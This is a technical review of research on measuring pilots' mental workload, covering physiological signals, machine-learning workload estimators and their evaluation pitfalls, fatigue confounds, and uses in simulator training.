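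They also had to set headings from memory. A recorded voice gave a new heading about every 22 seconds. At level 0, the pilot set the heading just given. At level 1 he set the one before it, and at level 3 the one from three commands earlier. A pilot at level 3 who heard 090, 120, 250 and 310 would set 090 on hearing 310, while remembering the other three. The pilots did each level twice, in mixed order, for about five minutes each time.

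This is a clever design for testing physiological measures because it varied how much the pilots had to remember while keeping the work for their hands and eyes about the same. At every level, they heard 13 commands in each five-minute block.

The pilots' ratings on the five-point Instantaneous Self-Assessment scale rose from an average of 1.21 at level 0 to 3.96 at level 3. Accuracy on the headings hardly changed between levels 0 and 1, fell slightly at level 2 and was about 27 percentage points lower at level 3 than at level 0. The time the pilots took to notice altitude errors did not change significantly.

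The four levels make six pairs. For each measure, the table shows which pairs had a statistically significant average difference across the pilots.

| Measure | Pairs of levels it told apart |
|---|---|
| Self-rating | All six |
| Heading accuracy | 0–3, 1–3, 2–3 |
| Frontal theta, midline (electrode Fz) | 0–2, 0–3, 1–3 |
| Frontal theta, left (electrode F3) | 0–3 |
| Frontal theta, right (electrode F4) | None |
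| Parietal alpha | None |
| Deoxygenated blood, left | All except 0–1 |
| Deoxygenated blood, right | 0–3, 1–3, 2–3 |
| Oxygenated blood, left | 0–3, 1–2, 2–3 |
| Oxygenated blood, right | 0–1, 1–2, 1–3 |
| Heart rate | 0–2, 0–3, 1–2, 1–3 |
| Average time between heartbeats | 0–2, 0–3, 1–2, 1–3 |
| Other heart rate variability measures | None |
| Gaze | None |
| Skin conductance | 0–3 |
| Breathing rate | 1–3 |
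| Blood pressure and skin temperature | None |

Of all the recordings, deoxygenated blood on the left side of the head was the best measure of workload. Hamann and colleagues at one point in their discussion call oxygenated blood the best, but their results don't support this. Measuring oxygenated blood distinguished several pairs of workload levels, but the estimates alternately rose and fell on both sides of the head as the task got steadily harder, so it is no use as a gauge of workload. The researchers suspect that the long blocks, or infrared light from the eye-tracking glasses, may have spoiled the signal.

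Theta power at Fz, an electrode on the midline at the front of the head, rose at every step. Judging by the difference in log power, it was about 20% higher at level 3 than at level 0. It could separate levels two or more steps apart, but not any neighbouring ones.

Heart rate was practically the same at levels 0 and 1, then rose by about 4 beats per minute at level 2 and about 8 at level 3. Pilots evidently varied a great deal around these averages. The reported standard error implies that the change in heart rate from the easiest to the hardest level had a standard deviation of about 9 beats per minute across pilots. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly one pilot in five would have shown no rise.

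The trial by Hamann and colleagues is good evidence for heart rate as a measure of workload but rather poor evidence for heart rate variability, which they also conclude did well. The variability measure that succeeded was the average time between beats, which is essentially the inverse of heart rate. Three measures of how much the intervals vary, including RMSSD, showed no significant effect, and a fourth showed an overall effect but could not separate any two levels.

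Parietal alpha did not change significantly at any of the three electrodes. Hamann and colleagues had found the same in earlier work, as had one of the MATB studies reviewed by Pontiggia and colleagues. Hamann and colleagues think constant switching between tasks hides the effect. If they are right, alpha will be a poor measure of workload in most cockpits, and so will the task load index, which has alpha as its denominator.

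The null result for gaze is less informative. The trial measured how long pilots looked at each display and how often they switched between displays, but the displays were equally useful at every level, so the pilots had little reason to change where they looked. The trial also lost two pilots' eye data to recording faults, and the paper reports no results for pupil size or blinks.

The study had only 14 pilots, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none. Heart rate rose by nearly 5 beats per minute between levels 2 and 3, more than it rose between levels 0 and 2, but it varied too much for the rise to be significant. The fNIRS analysis used a less strict correction for multiple comparisons than the others, which made it somewhat easier for the fNIRS differences in the table to reach significance.

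Asking the pilots was the simplest measure, and it outperformed every recording. The result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the pilots had to know which level they were on to do the task and may have been rating its known difficulty as well as their own workload. The sensor measures did not use this information. Even so, anyone who proposes to put electrodes on a pilot should be able to explain what they add to a question that takes two seconds to answer. The best justification is that electrodes can keep recording when nobody can ask the pilot.

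### What the reviews add

Tao and colleagues reviewed 91 studies, more than a third of them from aviation. The studies tested 78 physiological measures a total of 403 times, and 292 of the tests (72%) showed a significant relationship with workload. If the measures were unrelated to workload, about 5% of the tests would be expected to show one by chance. Selective publication could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

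In aviation the results varied more between types of measure:

| Type of measure | Significant results in aviation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 20 of 27 | 74% |
| Heart and circulation | 69 of 96 | 72% |
| Eye movement | 25 of 44 | 57% |
| Breathing | 4 of 11 | 36% |

These percentages are the share of tests in which each measure was significant, not scores for how well it tracks workload. Heart rate was significant in 12 of 21 aviation tests, and the average time between beats in 9 of 11. The two carry almost the same information, so the gap must come mainly from differences between the studies. Half of the 91 studies had 16 participants or fewer, and small studies often miss real effects. Tao and colleagues advise caution because the studies differed so much in their tasks and designs.

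A count like this also includes significant results in either direction. Tao and colleagues report that RMSSD mostly rose with workload, whereas Alsanousi and Prabhu expect it to fall. Luzzani and colleagues list blink rate as rising, while Tao and colleagues describe studies in which it fell. A measure that rose in half the studies and fell in the other half would get a perfect score, but a pilot's reading would be impossible to interpret.

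The DLR trial's better result for theta power than for alpha is in line with earlier work across all fields, in which theta was significant in 13 of 17 tests and alpha in 11 of 18. Its blood pressure result is not. All eight earlier studies of systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual figures, found an effect, but the DLR trial could not separate any two levels with it. The trial's pilots rated even the hardest level as high rather than extreme, and blood pressure may respond more clearly when people are under greater strain.

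Newer reviews focus more on whether the measures would work outside the laboratory. Alsanousi and Prabhu conclude that EEG and fNIRS are the most specific to thinking but the hardest to use, while heart and skin sensors are easy to wear but respond to any kind of arousal. They found no signal that was both specific and practical. Luzzani and colleagues examined 29 papers and found no real-time method reliable enough to build into the next generation of aircraft.

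### Measures that respond but disagree

Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, tested whether measures that respond to workload also identify the same people as heavily loaded. Their 150 participants, about ten times as many as in a typical study of this kind, operated a simulated uncrewed ground vehicle and watched for threats, changes, or both at once. The researchers recorded EEG, heart activity, eye movements, blood oxygen at the front of the brain, and the speed of blood flow to the brain.

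Several measures responded to differences in task demand, but not all to the same differences. The time people's eyes rested on one spot and the EEG task load index distinguished doing both tasks from doing one. Other measures distinguished the threat task from the change task but were worse at detecting the extra load of doing both.

Matthews and colleagues then looked for a general workload factor, a single underlying quantity that would make a person's readings high or low together, but found none. An earlier report on the experiment, *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014), described several separate factors, each tied to a single kind of recording. Heart measures grouped with other heart measures, for example, but not with EEG.

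Workload measures can all rise with demand and still rank pilots differently. In a hypothetical example, two pilots move from an easy task to a hard one. Pilot A's heart rate rises by 15 beats per minute and theta power by 5%, while pilot B's heart rate rises by 1 beat per minute and theta power by 35%. The average increases are 8 beats per minute and 20%, about the same as in the DLR trial. A researcher could correctly report that both measures respond to workload, but A is the more heavily loaded pilot according to heart rate, and B according to theta.

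Noise in the recordings is unlikely to be the whole explanation for this kind of disagreement, because Matthews and colleagues found that the individual measures were reliable.

People's bodies may also respond differently, so that one person's heart reacts strongly to any challenge while another's barely changes. If so, comparing pilots with each other would be misleading, but comparing each pilot with his or her own normal readings might still work. Matthews and colleagues found some support for this. When they compared how much each person's readings changed between low and high workload, rather than the raw readings, heart rate variability and blood oxygen at the front of the brain did correlate. They suggest that both reflect effort.

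The measures may disagree because workload is not a single quantity. Theta power may track memory load, gaze may track the need to look around, and skin conductance may track how worried the person is. A hard task often increases memory load, the need to look around and worry, but not always by the same amount. Researchers usually take low heart rate variability and high beta power as signs of high workload, but in some simulations described in a 2019 paper by Matthews and colleagues, harder conditions raised variability or lowered beta power.

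These explanations could all be true, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. But the results are hard to account for without the last one, because physical differences between people can't explain why a group's average on the same measure would rise with demand in one task and fall in another.

A manufacturer can still use heart rate or theta to compare two cockpits, as long as enough pilots fly both and the tasks are similar. Judging one pilot at one moment is much harder. Tao and colleagues recommend combining several measures, and Alsanousi and Prabhu advise choosing measures with different sources of interference, such as heart rate and pupil size. This should help if the measures all track the same quantity imperfectly, because their errors will partly cancel out. It helps less if they track different quantities, even accurately. For example, an average of memory load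 and anxiety could stay the same if memory load doubled and anxiety vanished, or the reverse, and the pilot might be in trouble in only one of those cases.

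## Turning signals into a running estimate, and how far to trust it

Software can compute a running estimate of a person's workload from signals, behaviour or task data. The estimate is a number or a category. In a cockpit, it might be "low" or "high" and change every few seconds. Researchers usually build such software with machine learning. They give a program many examples of signals from easy and hard flying, and the program finds patterns that separate the two. Published accuracies range from little better than guessing to 98%, but some of the highest come from tests that were easier than they look.

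### From raw signal to estimate

In one typical project, 17 pilots wore six EEG electrodes in a light aircraft. Each pilot watched an instructor fly a circuit of the airfield and then flew the next circuit. Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions*, reanalysed the recordings in the usual steps:

1. **Cleaning.** They used recordings from which software had already filtered out slow drift and repaired bursts of interference.
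2. **Cutting into windows.** They divided each circuit, which took about 500 seconds, into two-second windows.
3. **Computing features.** They described each window with 72 numbers. Thirty of these were the power in five frequency bands at each electrode, and the rest were statistics such as the average and spread of the voltage. They kept the 25 most informative.
4. **Labelling.** They marked every window from the first circuit "low" and every window from the second "high".
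5. **Training.** A program gave each feature a weight, so that the weighted sum came out large for "high" windows and small for "low" ones.
6. **Testing.** The resulting model classified windows left out of its training, and the researchers counted how many it got right.

The model's accuracy averaged 84.6% and ranged from 60% to 98% across individual pilots. An earlier analysis of the same flights had reached about 70%.

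A short window reacts quickly but contains little data, and slow signals such as blood oxygen take many seconds to change. Many researchers use long windows that overlap. A 30-second window that moves forward in 10-second steps gives a new estimate every 10 seconds, but each estimate describes the past 30 seconds. Ten seconds after a pilot becomes overloaded, two-thirds of the data in the window still comes from the calm period before.

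### What each label teaches the model

No one can measure a pilot's true workload directly, so the model always learns to predict a substitute label.

The easiest label is task difficulty, which the experimenter knows in advance. A model trained on this label can use any difference between the easy and hard flights to tell them apart. Haseeb and colleagues acknowledge that, in the flights they analysed, the pilots moved the controls only in the "high" workload circuit and always flew that circuit second. The model could therefore have used muscle activity or the passage of time. "Low workload" here meant watching somebody else fly, so a model trained this way may well classify every monitoring pilot as lightly loaded, however hard the pilot is working to follow the flight.

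With ratings as labels, a model learns to predict what pilots would report. Pilots use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress*, tried to correct for this. Their 35 pilots flew a real Cessna 172 with an instructor, wearing a chest strap that recorded the heart and a wristband that recorded skin conductance and temperature. After each of four manoeuvres (takeoff, steep turn, stall and landing), they rated their workload from 0 to 10. The researchers then calculated

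residual = rating − pilot's average − manoeuvre's average + overall average

and labelled the manoeuvre "high" if the result was above zero. Suppose that a pilot's average rating is 6 and the pilot gives the landing a 7. Landings averaged 5.57 in this group and all four manoeuvres together averaged 4.89, so the residual is 7 − 6 − 5.57 + 4.89, or 0.32. The pilot found this landing slightly harder than one would expect, and the label is "high".

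This correction helped. The best workload model scored 0.60 with residual labels, 0.55 when the researchers corrected only for the manoeuvre, and 0.52 when they split the raw ratings at the median. The score, called macro F1, gives equal weight to "high" and "low"; 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. But with residual labels, if a stall overloaded every pilot equally, none of them would get a "high" label for it. The calculation also needs all four of a pilot's ratings, so it can only be done after landing, and Xu and colleagues suggest debriefing as the most plausible use.

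Performance can also serve as a label. In *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs*, Shama, Emmanouilidou and Tashev (2026) used a score from a pilot training system that combines flight data with task difficulty and the person's skill and rate of learning. They reasoned that performance depends largely on mental effort once difficulty and skill are accounted for. That is plausible for trainees who are trying hard, but someone who flies badly out of boredom would be hard to distinguish from someone who is overloaded.

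*Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction* (Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues, 2025) compared three labels for the same flights. The data came from seven professional helicopter pilots who flew a routine reconnaissance mission and then a difficult sea rescue in a highly realistic simulator. A model was used to distinguish moments of high workload from those of low workload. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random "high" moment above a random "low" one, so guessing gives 0.5.

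| Source of the label | Score |
|---|---|
| Pilots' spoken ratings during the flight | 0.84 |
| Pilots' NASA-TLX answers afterwards | 0.73 |
| Experts' advance predictions of the NASA-TLX answers | 0.62 |

Spoken ratings and questionnaires also differed in window length and in the dividing line between high and low, so the labels don't account for the whole gap. Still, the experts' predictions, which are close to a task-difficulty label, were the hardest label to predict from the pilots' signals and flying. Even professional instructors who had studied the mission were not very good at foreseeing which moments the pilots would find demanding.

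### Why it matters whose data are in the test

A model can look accurate because it has memorised the people in its training data. Suppose three pilots have these heart rates, in beats per minute:

| Pilot | Easy flight | Hard flight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 66 |
| B | 72 | 78 |
| C | 66 | 72 |

In this example, every pilot's heart rate is 6 beats per minute higher on the hard flight than on the easy one. Pilot A's rises from 60 to 66 and pilot B's from 72 to 78. A researcher trains a flexible model on half of the time windows from A and B and tests it on the other half. The model will learn that 60 and 72 mean "easy" and that 66 and 78 mean "hard", so it will label almost every test window correctly. Its accuracy falls from nearly 100% to zero on pilot C, whose rate rises from 66 to 72. The model labels both of C's flights wrongly because 66 was A's rate on the hard flight and 72 was B's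 rate on the easy one.

Subtracting each pilot's resting heart rate would fix the problem in this example, if somebody records it beforehand. It would not help with pilots whose hearts don't speed up under load, and the DLR trial suggests that such pilots are not rare.

To find out how well a model would work on a new pilot, researchers train it on all the pilots but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each pilot. Xu and colleagues did this with their 35 pilots and also ran two tests with a separate model for each pilot. The table gives the best score in each test.

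| What the model had seen in training | Workload | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Other windows from the same pilot and the same manoeuvres | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| The same pilot's other manoeuvres | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Other pilots only | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The scores in the top row probably come from recognising the manoeuvre. They can't come from telling pilots apart, because each model used data from only one pilot. All the windows from one landing have the same label, and neighbouring windows share 20 of their 30 seconds, so a model trained on part of a landing can label a test window from the same landing by its resemblance to the training windows. When the researchers held back a whole manoeuvre for testing, the advantage disappeared.

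The 0.39 for workload is worse than guessing, probably because the labels compare each manoeuvre with the pilot's own average. If the manoeuvre left out is "high", the remaining three tend to be "low", which biases the model towards the wrong answer. With only four manoeuvres per pilot, this test is weak evidence of what a personal model could do with more data.

The 0.60 for new pilots corresponds to the right answer for 60% of manoeuvres, which is statistically better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67). This is the relevant figure for an airline that wants to put sensors on a pilot and get an estimate the same day, and it is far too low for that use.

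### A 98.2% accuracy and an F-35 simulator

In *Research on Pilot Workload Identification Based on EEG* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 33 flight trainees flew three ten-minute circuits in a Cessna 172 simulator: one in clear weather, one in thick fog, and one in fog with an engine failure. A neural network then classified their EEG as low, medium or high workload with 98.2% accuracy, one of the highest figures reported in the field.

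The paper describes the split between training and test data in two incompatible ways. One passage describes training on data from 25 trainees and testing on data from the other 8, which would be a fair test on new people. A later passage calls the split "subject-level" but describes randomly dividing samples from all participants, which would put data from the same trainees in both sets. Both versions fit the stated proportions of roughly 75% to 25%, so it is impossible to tell from those proportions which is right.

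The labels are a problem even if the 8 test trainees were new to the model. Everybody flew the three circuits in the same order, from easy to hard, so the "high" recording always came from the last 10 minutes of a 45-minute session. The strongest change in the EEG was a rise in alpha power, from 0.78 in clear weather to 1.37 in the flight with the engine failure. Most researchers expect alpha to fall with workload and to rise as people tire, so this change may reflect fatigue rather than workload.

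The engine also failed only in the third of the circuit's five legs. Until then, the trainees flew the same route in the same fog as on the medium flight, but the researchers labelled the whole flight "high". If this shared part took up a quarter of each flight, a model that responded only to current workload could do no better than chance at telling "medium" from "high" there, and its expected accuracy over the three flights would be at most about 92%. An expected accuracy of 98.2% would be possible only if the shared part lasted about 30 seconds or less. The trainees may have been tense because they expected a failure, or the network may have used later parts of the flight to classify earlier ones. But the simplest explanation is that the network learned to recognise which recording a sample came from.

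For *Predicting Pilot Workloads Using Physiological Measures*, Carlsen, Manzi and colleagues (2025) studied seven pilots in an F-35 simulator. They recorded heart activity, blood oxygen in the brain and pupil size during a simple flight and then during an instrument approach in very low visibility, when a navigation aid failed for about 30 seconds. The pilots' average Bedford workload rating rose from 2.7 to 7.1. The best models trained on individual pilots classified the data as "low" or "high" workload with 91% accuracy, compared with 76% for the best models trained on the whole group and 51% for a baseline that ignored the signals.

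Carlsen and colleagues conclude that personal models are better. This makes sense if people's bodies respond differently to workload, and the example of pilots A, B and C shows how such differences can cause errors in a group model. But the personal models here were also given an easier task, since each only had to distinguish two recordings of one person. The easy flight always came first, and the data contained thousands of observations per minute, most of them nearly identical to the ones just before and after. The researchers don't report a test on a later flight by the same pilot or on a pilot left out of training.

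They do question what the models had learned. Pupil size was the most useful feature for some of the pilots, but comparing it with what the pilots said during the flight suggested that the model may have been detecting when they looked down at their instruments. Pilots have to fly by their instruments in low visibility, so looking down would distinguish the two flights very well without measuring workload.

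### Pretrained models and new people

One way that might improve workload estimates for new people is to start from a model already trained on a large collection of brain recordings. These pretrained models, often called brain foundation models, turn raw EEG into general-purpose features. Researchers then train a small additional model to estimate workload from those features.

Shama and colleagues tried two of these, LaBraM and CBraMod, with 30 people in a virtual-reality flight simulator. Most had little experience of flying or virtual reality. Over five days, each person practised approaches and level flight in up to 90 two-minute trials. In the main comparison, the researchers trained the models on 11 people and tested them on 5 others, using one person's data at a time.

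The best pretrained version, built on LaBraM, gave estimates that correlated 0.29 with the training system's score, so they accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in that score. An older method that used EEG band power with a small neural network reached 0.30. The researchers combined each of the two pretrained models with four kinds of additional model, and only three of the eight combinations beat the earlier methods that used the same kind. These results don't support their claim that the pretrained models consistently outperformed earlier methods.

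The correlation may be weak partly because the label, the training system's score, measures workload only indirectly. The test also included only five people. LaBraM improved when the researchers added recordings from 14 more people to the training data, even though those people had worn different electrode caps, so larger datasets may help.

Other results on new people are better. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* (2026) cites a simulator study that detected workload from EEG with 82.6% accuracy on pilots outside the training set. Results on new people evidently vary a lot between tasks and labels, and Xu and colleagues found 0.60 in real aircraft, so we can't assume that the better figures will carry over.

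### Fatigue and other states that resemble workload

A model can pass a fair test on new pilots and still respond to something other than workload. Fatigue is the most worrying possibility, because pilots on long flights get tired whatever their workload.

Hamann and Carstengerdes designed a pair of DLR experiments to separate the two. In both experiments, they used the same simulator, sensors and type of memory task, and recorded EEG and fNIRS together.

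In the workload experiment, 35 people worked at four levels of difficulty in random order. The researchers kept the task to about 45 minutes because earlier work suggested that fatigue starts to show in the EEG around then. Participants' fatigue ratings rose by only 0.69 points. In the fatigue experiment, people worked at one moderate level for 90 minutes. Their workload ratings and performance stayed constant, apart from some early improvement with practice, while their fatigue ratings rose by 1.42 points.

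Activity at the front of the brain increased with workload, and the researchers could tell all four levels apart only by combining EEG and fNIRS. But the frontal EEG measures also increased in the fatigue experiment, where the task never got harder. The fNIRS results were less clear, and Hamann and Carstengerdes say only that fNIRS might be able to distinguish workload from fatigue. Alpha and beta power towards the back of the head did not change with workload.

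The fatigue people felt in the two experiments is hard to measure exactly. Participants rated their own fatigue at 2.77 by the end of the workload experiment and 3.03 by the end of the fatigue experiment, a small difference. The two groups may have used the scale differently, so the researchers relied on the change within each experiment. Randomizing the order of the levels kept fatigue from biasing the workload result, since people were no more tired on average at the hard levels than at the easy ones.

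A tired pilot needs different help from a pilot who has too much to do, and an estimate that rises for both can't show which kind is needed. This is true even if frontal EEG measured workload correctly both times. It may have done so if workload is the share of a person's capacity that a task takes up and fatigue shrinks that capacity, because the same task would then take up a larger share after 90 minutes. The participants' steady workload ratings are evidence against this, though ratings can be wrong.

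Hamann and Carstengerdes also review what other researchers have found about states that affect the same frequency bands:

| State | Theta power | Alpha power |
|---|---|---|
| High workload | Rises | Falls |
| Mental fatigue | Rises | Rises |
| Lack of sleep | Rises | Falls |
| Mind wandering, or being out of the loop | No typical change given | Rises |

Lack of sleep produces the same pattern as high workload, so a pilot who slept badly could look overloaded during a quiet cruise. Negative emotions also affect theta power at the front of the head. Frequent task switching may hide the expected fall in alpha power, and perhaps did so in the DLR cockpit trial.

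Higher workload lowers alpha power and fatigue raises it, so their effects can cancel out. Suppose a rested pilot's alpha power is 10 units in an easy cruise. A difficult diversion might lower it by 20%, to 8. If several hours of flying have already raised it by 25%, to 12.5, the same 20% fall brings it back to 10, the rested pilot's reading in an easy cruise. A system that watched for low alpha would miss the overload in the tired pilot, who is less able to cope with it.

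In 2013, Roy and colleagues found that mixing workload with fatigue made workload classification less accurate. Hamann and Carstengerdes know of no other study that deliberately varied both to see how they interact. Many experiments avoid the problem by keeping sessions short and participants rested. This is a sensible way to isolate workload, but it leaves the resulting models untested in the conditions of a long flight.

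### From the simulator to the aircraft

In flight, vibration and sunlight disturb the sensors, and mistakes have real consequences. Gateau, Ayaz and Dehais (2018), in *In silico vs. Over the Clouds*, were among the first to run a workload estimate live in an aircraft. They recruited 28 private pilots, half for a simulator and half for a light aircraft with a safety pilot, and got usable data from 12 in each group.

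The pilots wore an fNIRS headband and repeated recorded air traffic instructions while they flew. Easy instructions reused the same digits, as in "speed 140, heading 140", and hard ones gave a different number for each item. The software trained a separate model on each pilot's first 10 instructions and then classified each of the next 10 as easy or hard. This is a stricter test than shuffling windows, because the model had to classify later instructions after training only on earlier ones.

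The classifier correctly classified an average of 76.7% of instructions in the simulator and 78.3% in the aircraft. With only 10 test instructions per pilot, individual scores varied widely, from 50% to 100% in the simulator and from 50% to 90% in flight. Gateau and colleagues count an individual score above 75% as better than chance and say that 17 of the 24 pilots passed, but only 14 did according to the individual results they list.

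The similar averages show that the method works about as well in an aircraft as in a simulator when a new model is trained for each pilot in the setting where it will be used. No model trained in the simulator was tested in the aircraft, so the results don't show whether one would work there. The two groups were also different people, and the aircraft headband had 4 measuring points instead of 16.

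A dividing line between "low" and "high" workload that suits the simulator might be in the wrong place for a real aircraft. On the hard instructions, the pilots in the aircraft made an average of 8.25 errors, compared with 5.33 in the simulator, and blood oxygen in one area at the front of the brain rose more in the aircraft. Flying a real aircraft probably left the pilots with less capacity for the memory task.

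More recent studies have used better sensors and more pilots, but they have done less to show whether the models transfer. Haseeb and colleagues reanalysed flights recorded with gel-free EEG electrodes, and their finished model took about 0.03 seconds to run. But they trained and tested on windows from the same two circuits by the same pilot. Xu and colleagues tested on new pilots in real flight, with the modest results described above, but their models had also been trained on real flights.

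Real flights also bring physical changes that don't occur in a simulator. In *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026) monitored four student pilots with wrist sensors. During flight, skin temperature rose by 2 to 5 °C in all four, and skin conductance rose steadily in the three with usable recordings. All four reported more fatigue after landing, but hardly any change in stress.

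The student with the largest rises practised engine failures at low altitude on a warm day, so the effects of the heat and the difficulty of the flight can't be separated. Two of the students also had peaks in skin conductance after the flight, while pushing the aircraft back to its parking spot. Four pilots are too few to estimate the size of these effects, but enough to show how easily a model could mistake a hot cabin or physical work for mental workload.

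### Adding the state of the flight

Hamann and Carstengerdes suggest giving the software information that the aircraft already has, such as the phase of flight, the weather, the condition of its systems, the time since takeoff and the amount of radio traffic. Higher activity at the front of the brain, together with a faster heart rate and a system failure message, would point to high workload. The same brain activity after several uneventful hours would more likely indicate fatigue.

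The best recent evidence for this comes from a helicopter simulator study by Roques and colleagues. They computed 76 features and tested them in three groups: the pilot's body (heart, breathing and gaze), the helicopter's movements and autopilot modes, and the pilot's use of the controls and radio. They used the pilots' spoken ratings as labels.

| Features | Score |
|---|---|
| Pilot's body | 0.70 |
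| Helicopter | 0.78 |
| Controls and radio | 0.76 |
| All three groups | 0.84 |

Adding flight data clearly improved on using physiological data alone. The helicopter data and the control data were each better than the physiological data, and the researchers question whether recording physiological data is worth the trouble. But they didn't test the helicopter and control data together without the physiological data, so it isn't clear how much the physiological sensors contributed to the best score. They also didn't use EEG, fNIRS or skin conductance.

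The result only indirectly supports what Hamann and Carstengerdes propose. The model received no weather reports or failure messages, and the researchers didn't test whether it could distinguish workload from fatigue. Every pilot's data appeared in the training set, although the researchers prevented the model from using a pilot's later ratings to predict earlier ones. The study had seven pilots, and the model's performance on new people remains unknown.

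Data on the state of the flight also don't capture differences between pilots. In the same storm with the same failed instrument, they would contribute equally to the workload estimates for a novice near the limit and a captain with plenty of capacity left. The more weight a model gives to such data, the closer it comes to measuring task demand rather than the pilot's workload. Data on how a pilot handles the controls partly avoid this problem, because the novice and the captain would handle them differently.

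Control data were useful in the helicopter because its pilots have to correct constantly with their hands and feet. How much the pedals and stick moved was among the features the model used most often. An airline pilot in cruise produces almost no such data. Roques and colleagues observed that their estimates seemed less accurate during tasks that the flight data didn't capture, and monitoring an autopilot is that kind of task.

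## Measuring workload in simulator training

A workload estimate that is too unreliable for the cockpit may still be useful in a simulator. If the estimate is wrong, the trainee gets an exercise that is too easy or too hard, and the instructor can choose a better one next time. The instructor also knows what the exercise requires at each moment and can ask the trainee what happened.

### What a flying score leaves out

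Two trainees can fly the same approach equally well even if only one has mental capacity to spare. An instructor who judges them only by their flying scores would move both to a harder exercise that only one is ready for.

Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2016), in *Fighter pilots' heart rate, heart rate variation and performance*, tested whether heart recordings could add this kind of information to an official test. Twenty-six Finnish Air Force pilots flew an instrument check ride in an F/A-18 simulator. The ride tests whether pilots can still fly safely without seeing outside. The researchers compared six parts of it, using data from 24 of the pilots. Average scores for the six parts ranged from 89.8% to 97.3%, well above the pass mark of 60%.

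The six parts can be compared in 15 pairs. The flying scores differed significantly in 7 pairs, and the heart measures differed in those 7 and 6 others. The pilots' hearts therefore responded to differences in the task that hardly affected how well they flew. The comparison slightly favours the heart measures, because a difference in any one of five heart measures counted, whereas there was only one flying score.

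Mansikka and colleagues compared parts of a flight, not pilots, so their results don't show that a pilot with a higher heart rate has less spare capacity than a colleague with the same score. The researchers suggest that a modified design could investigate this. The most convincing version would give both pilots an unexpected extra task and see which of them copes.

Neither steady flying nor experience is a good substitute for measuring workload. In *Multimodal workload assessment during simulator-based instrument flight training* (Ulvr, Michenka and colleagues, 2026), 25 Czech military students flew an instrument approach in a simulated Cessna 172. Several flew steadily despite a high heart rate or high workload ratings. The first-year students had no recorded flying hours and the fifth-years averaged 109, but the year groups overlapped considerably on most measures.

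### How practice changes workload

If a trainee's workload falls while their flying stays as good or improves, they have probably learned to do the task with less of their capacity. For *Assessment of the mental workload of trainee pilots of remotely operated aircraft*, Tang, Si and colleagues (2022) had 41 people with no flying experience steer a simulated drone between four points from memory, once a day for five days. Their average flight time fell from 253 seconds on day 1 to 136 seconds on day 4. Oxygenated blood at the left front of the brain, measured relative to the moments before the task, fell from 0.14 to 0.01 micromoles per litre by day 5.

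This is consistent with *Continuous monitoring of brain dynamics with functional near infrared spectroscopy*, which reports that brain activity fell with practice in most earlier studies, particularly in areas that control attention. But Tang and colleagues say that average and peak oxygen levels did not correlate with mental workload, and they don't report how the trainees' own workload ratings changed from day to day. The recordings are therefore good evidence that the trainees' brains responded less to the task, but weaker evidence that their workload fell.

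In *Investigations to Understand the Underlying Brain Processes Which Enhance Cognitive-Motor Learning*, Jaquess (2018) collected workload ratings and brain recordings from students who had never flown as they practised climbing and descending in a simulator. After an introductory visit, the students practised on four days, flying once in calm air and once in severe turbulence each day. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings fell with practice. Jaquess expected the brain recordings to change faster in calm air, but they changed at about the same rate in both conditions.

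The students' alpha power rose with practice, as one would expect if their brains were working less hard. Their theta power also rose, although theta usually rises with workload. Software that relied on theta might therefore show an instructor that a trainee was finding the task harder every day when it was getting easier. A rise in both bands is also typical of mental fatigue.

An instructor choosing the next exercise should therefore consider workload and flying together:

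| Flying | Workload | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | A harder exercise |
| Good | High | More practice at the same level |
| Poor | High | An easier exercise, or one part of the task at a time |
| Poor | Low | Ask the trainee, who may have given up or misunderstood the task |

### Gaze recordings and replay

An instructor can see an aircraft drift off its heading but cannot easily tell which instrument the trainee was looking at when the drift began. Eye trackers record this, and instructors can also use recordings of experts' eye movements to teach trainees where to look.

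Tai, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Flight Training Optimization with Instrument Failure*, ran a study with 30 trainees to test training based on where instructors look. They first recorded instructors flying a simulator with a failed main attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is banking or pitching. The training combined a lesson on how long the instructors looked at each instrument with video from the instructors' viewpoint, in which a red circle marked where they were looking. One group of trainees received this training and the other had ordinary training. Both groups then climbed, descended and turned with the same instrument failed.

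The gaze-trained group flew significantly more accurately on four of seven measures: descent rate and heading in the descent, and speed and bank angle in the turn. In the turn, they also looked at the failed instrument less often and more briefly. But they had just had lessons on this exact failure, which the ordinary training may not have covered, so they may have benefited from knowing what to do as well as where to look. Trainees reportedly needed between 15 and 68 flying hours to take part, yet their reported average is 112.8, so it is hard to be sure that the groups had similar experience.

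Instructors can use a trainee's gaze data in debriefing. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* (2026) proposes a screen that summarises gaze for each stage of an instrument approach. The screen would show, for example, that a trainee looked outside too much before the final descent and neglected altitude and vertical speed. This is more useful to a trainee than a workload figure because it identifies something they can change.

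Recordings can also help an instructor find the right moment to replay. Chowdhury and colleagues found that heart rate rose briefly in demanding phases of real training flights, while skin temperature climbed throughout the flight. Heart rate would therefore be better for this purpose.

Halldale's *AI Makes the Invisible More Visible in Simulator Training*, a trade article from September 2026, describes a product called Simvidence, which combines video and audio of a simulator session with measurements of the pilot's face, voice, gaze and head movements. It flags moments when these measurements depart from the pilot's usual behaviour. Instructors can also flag moments with a small button. Afterwards, they replay the flagged moments with the trainee and discuss what was going on.

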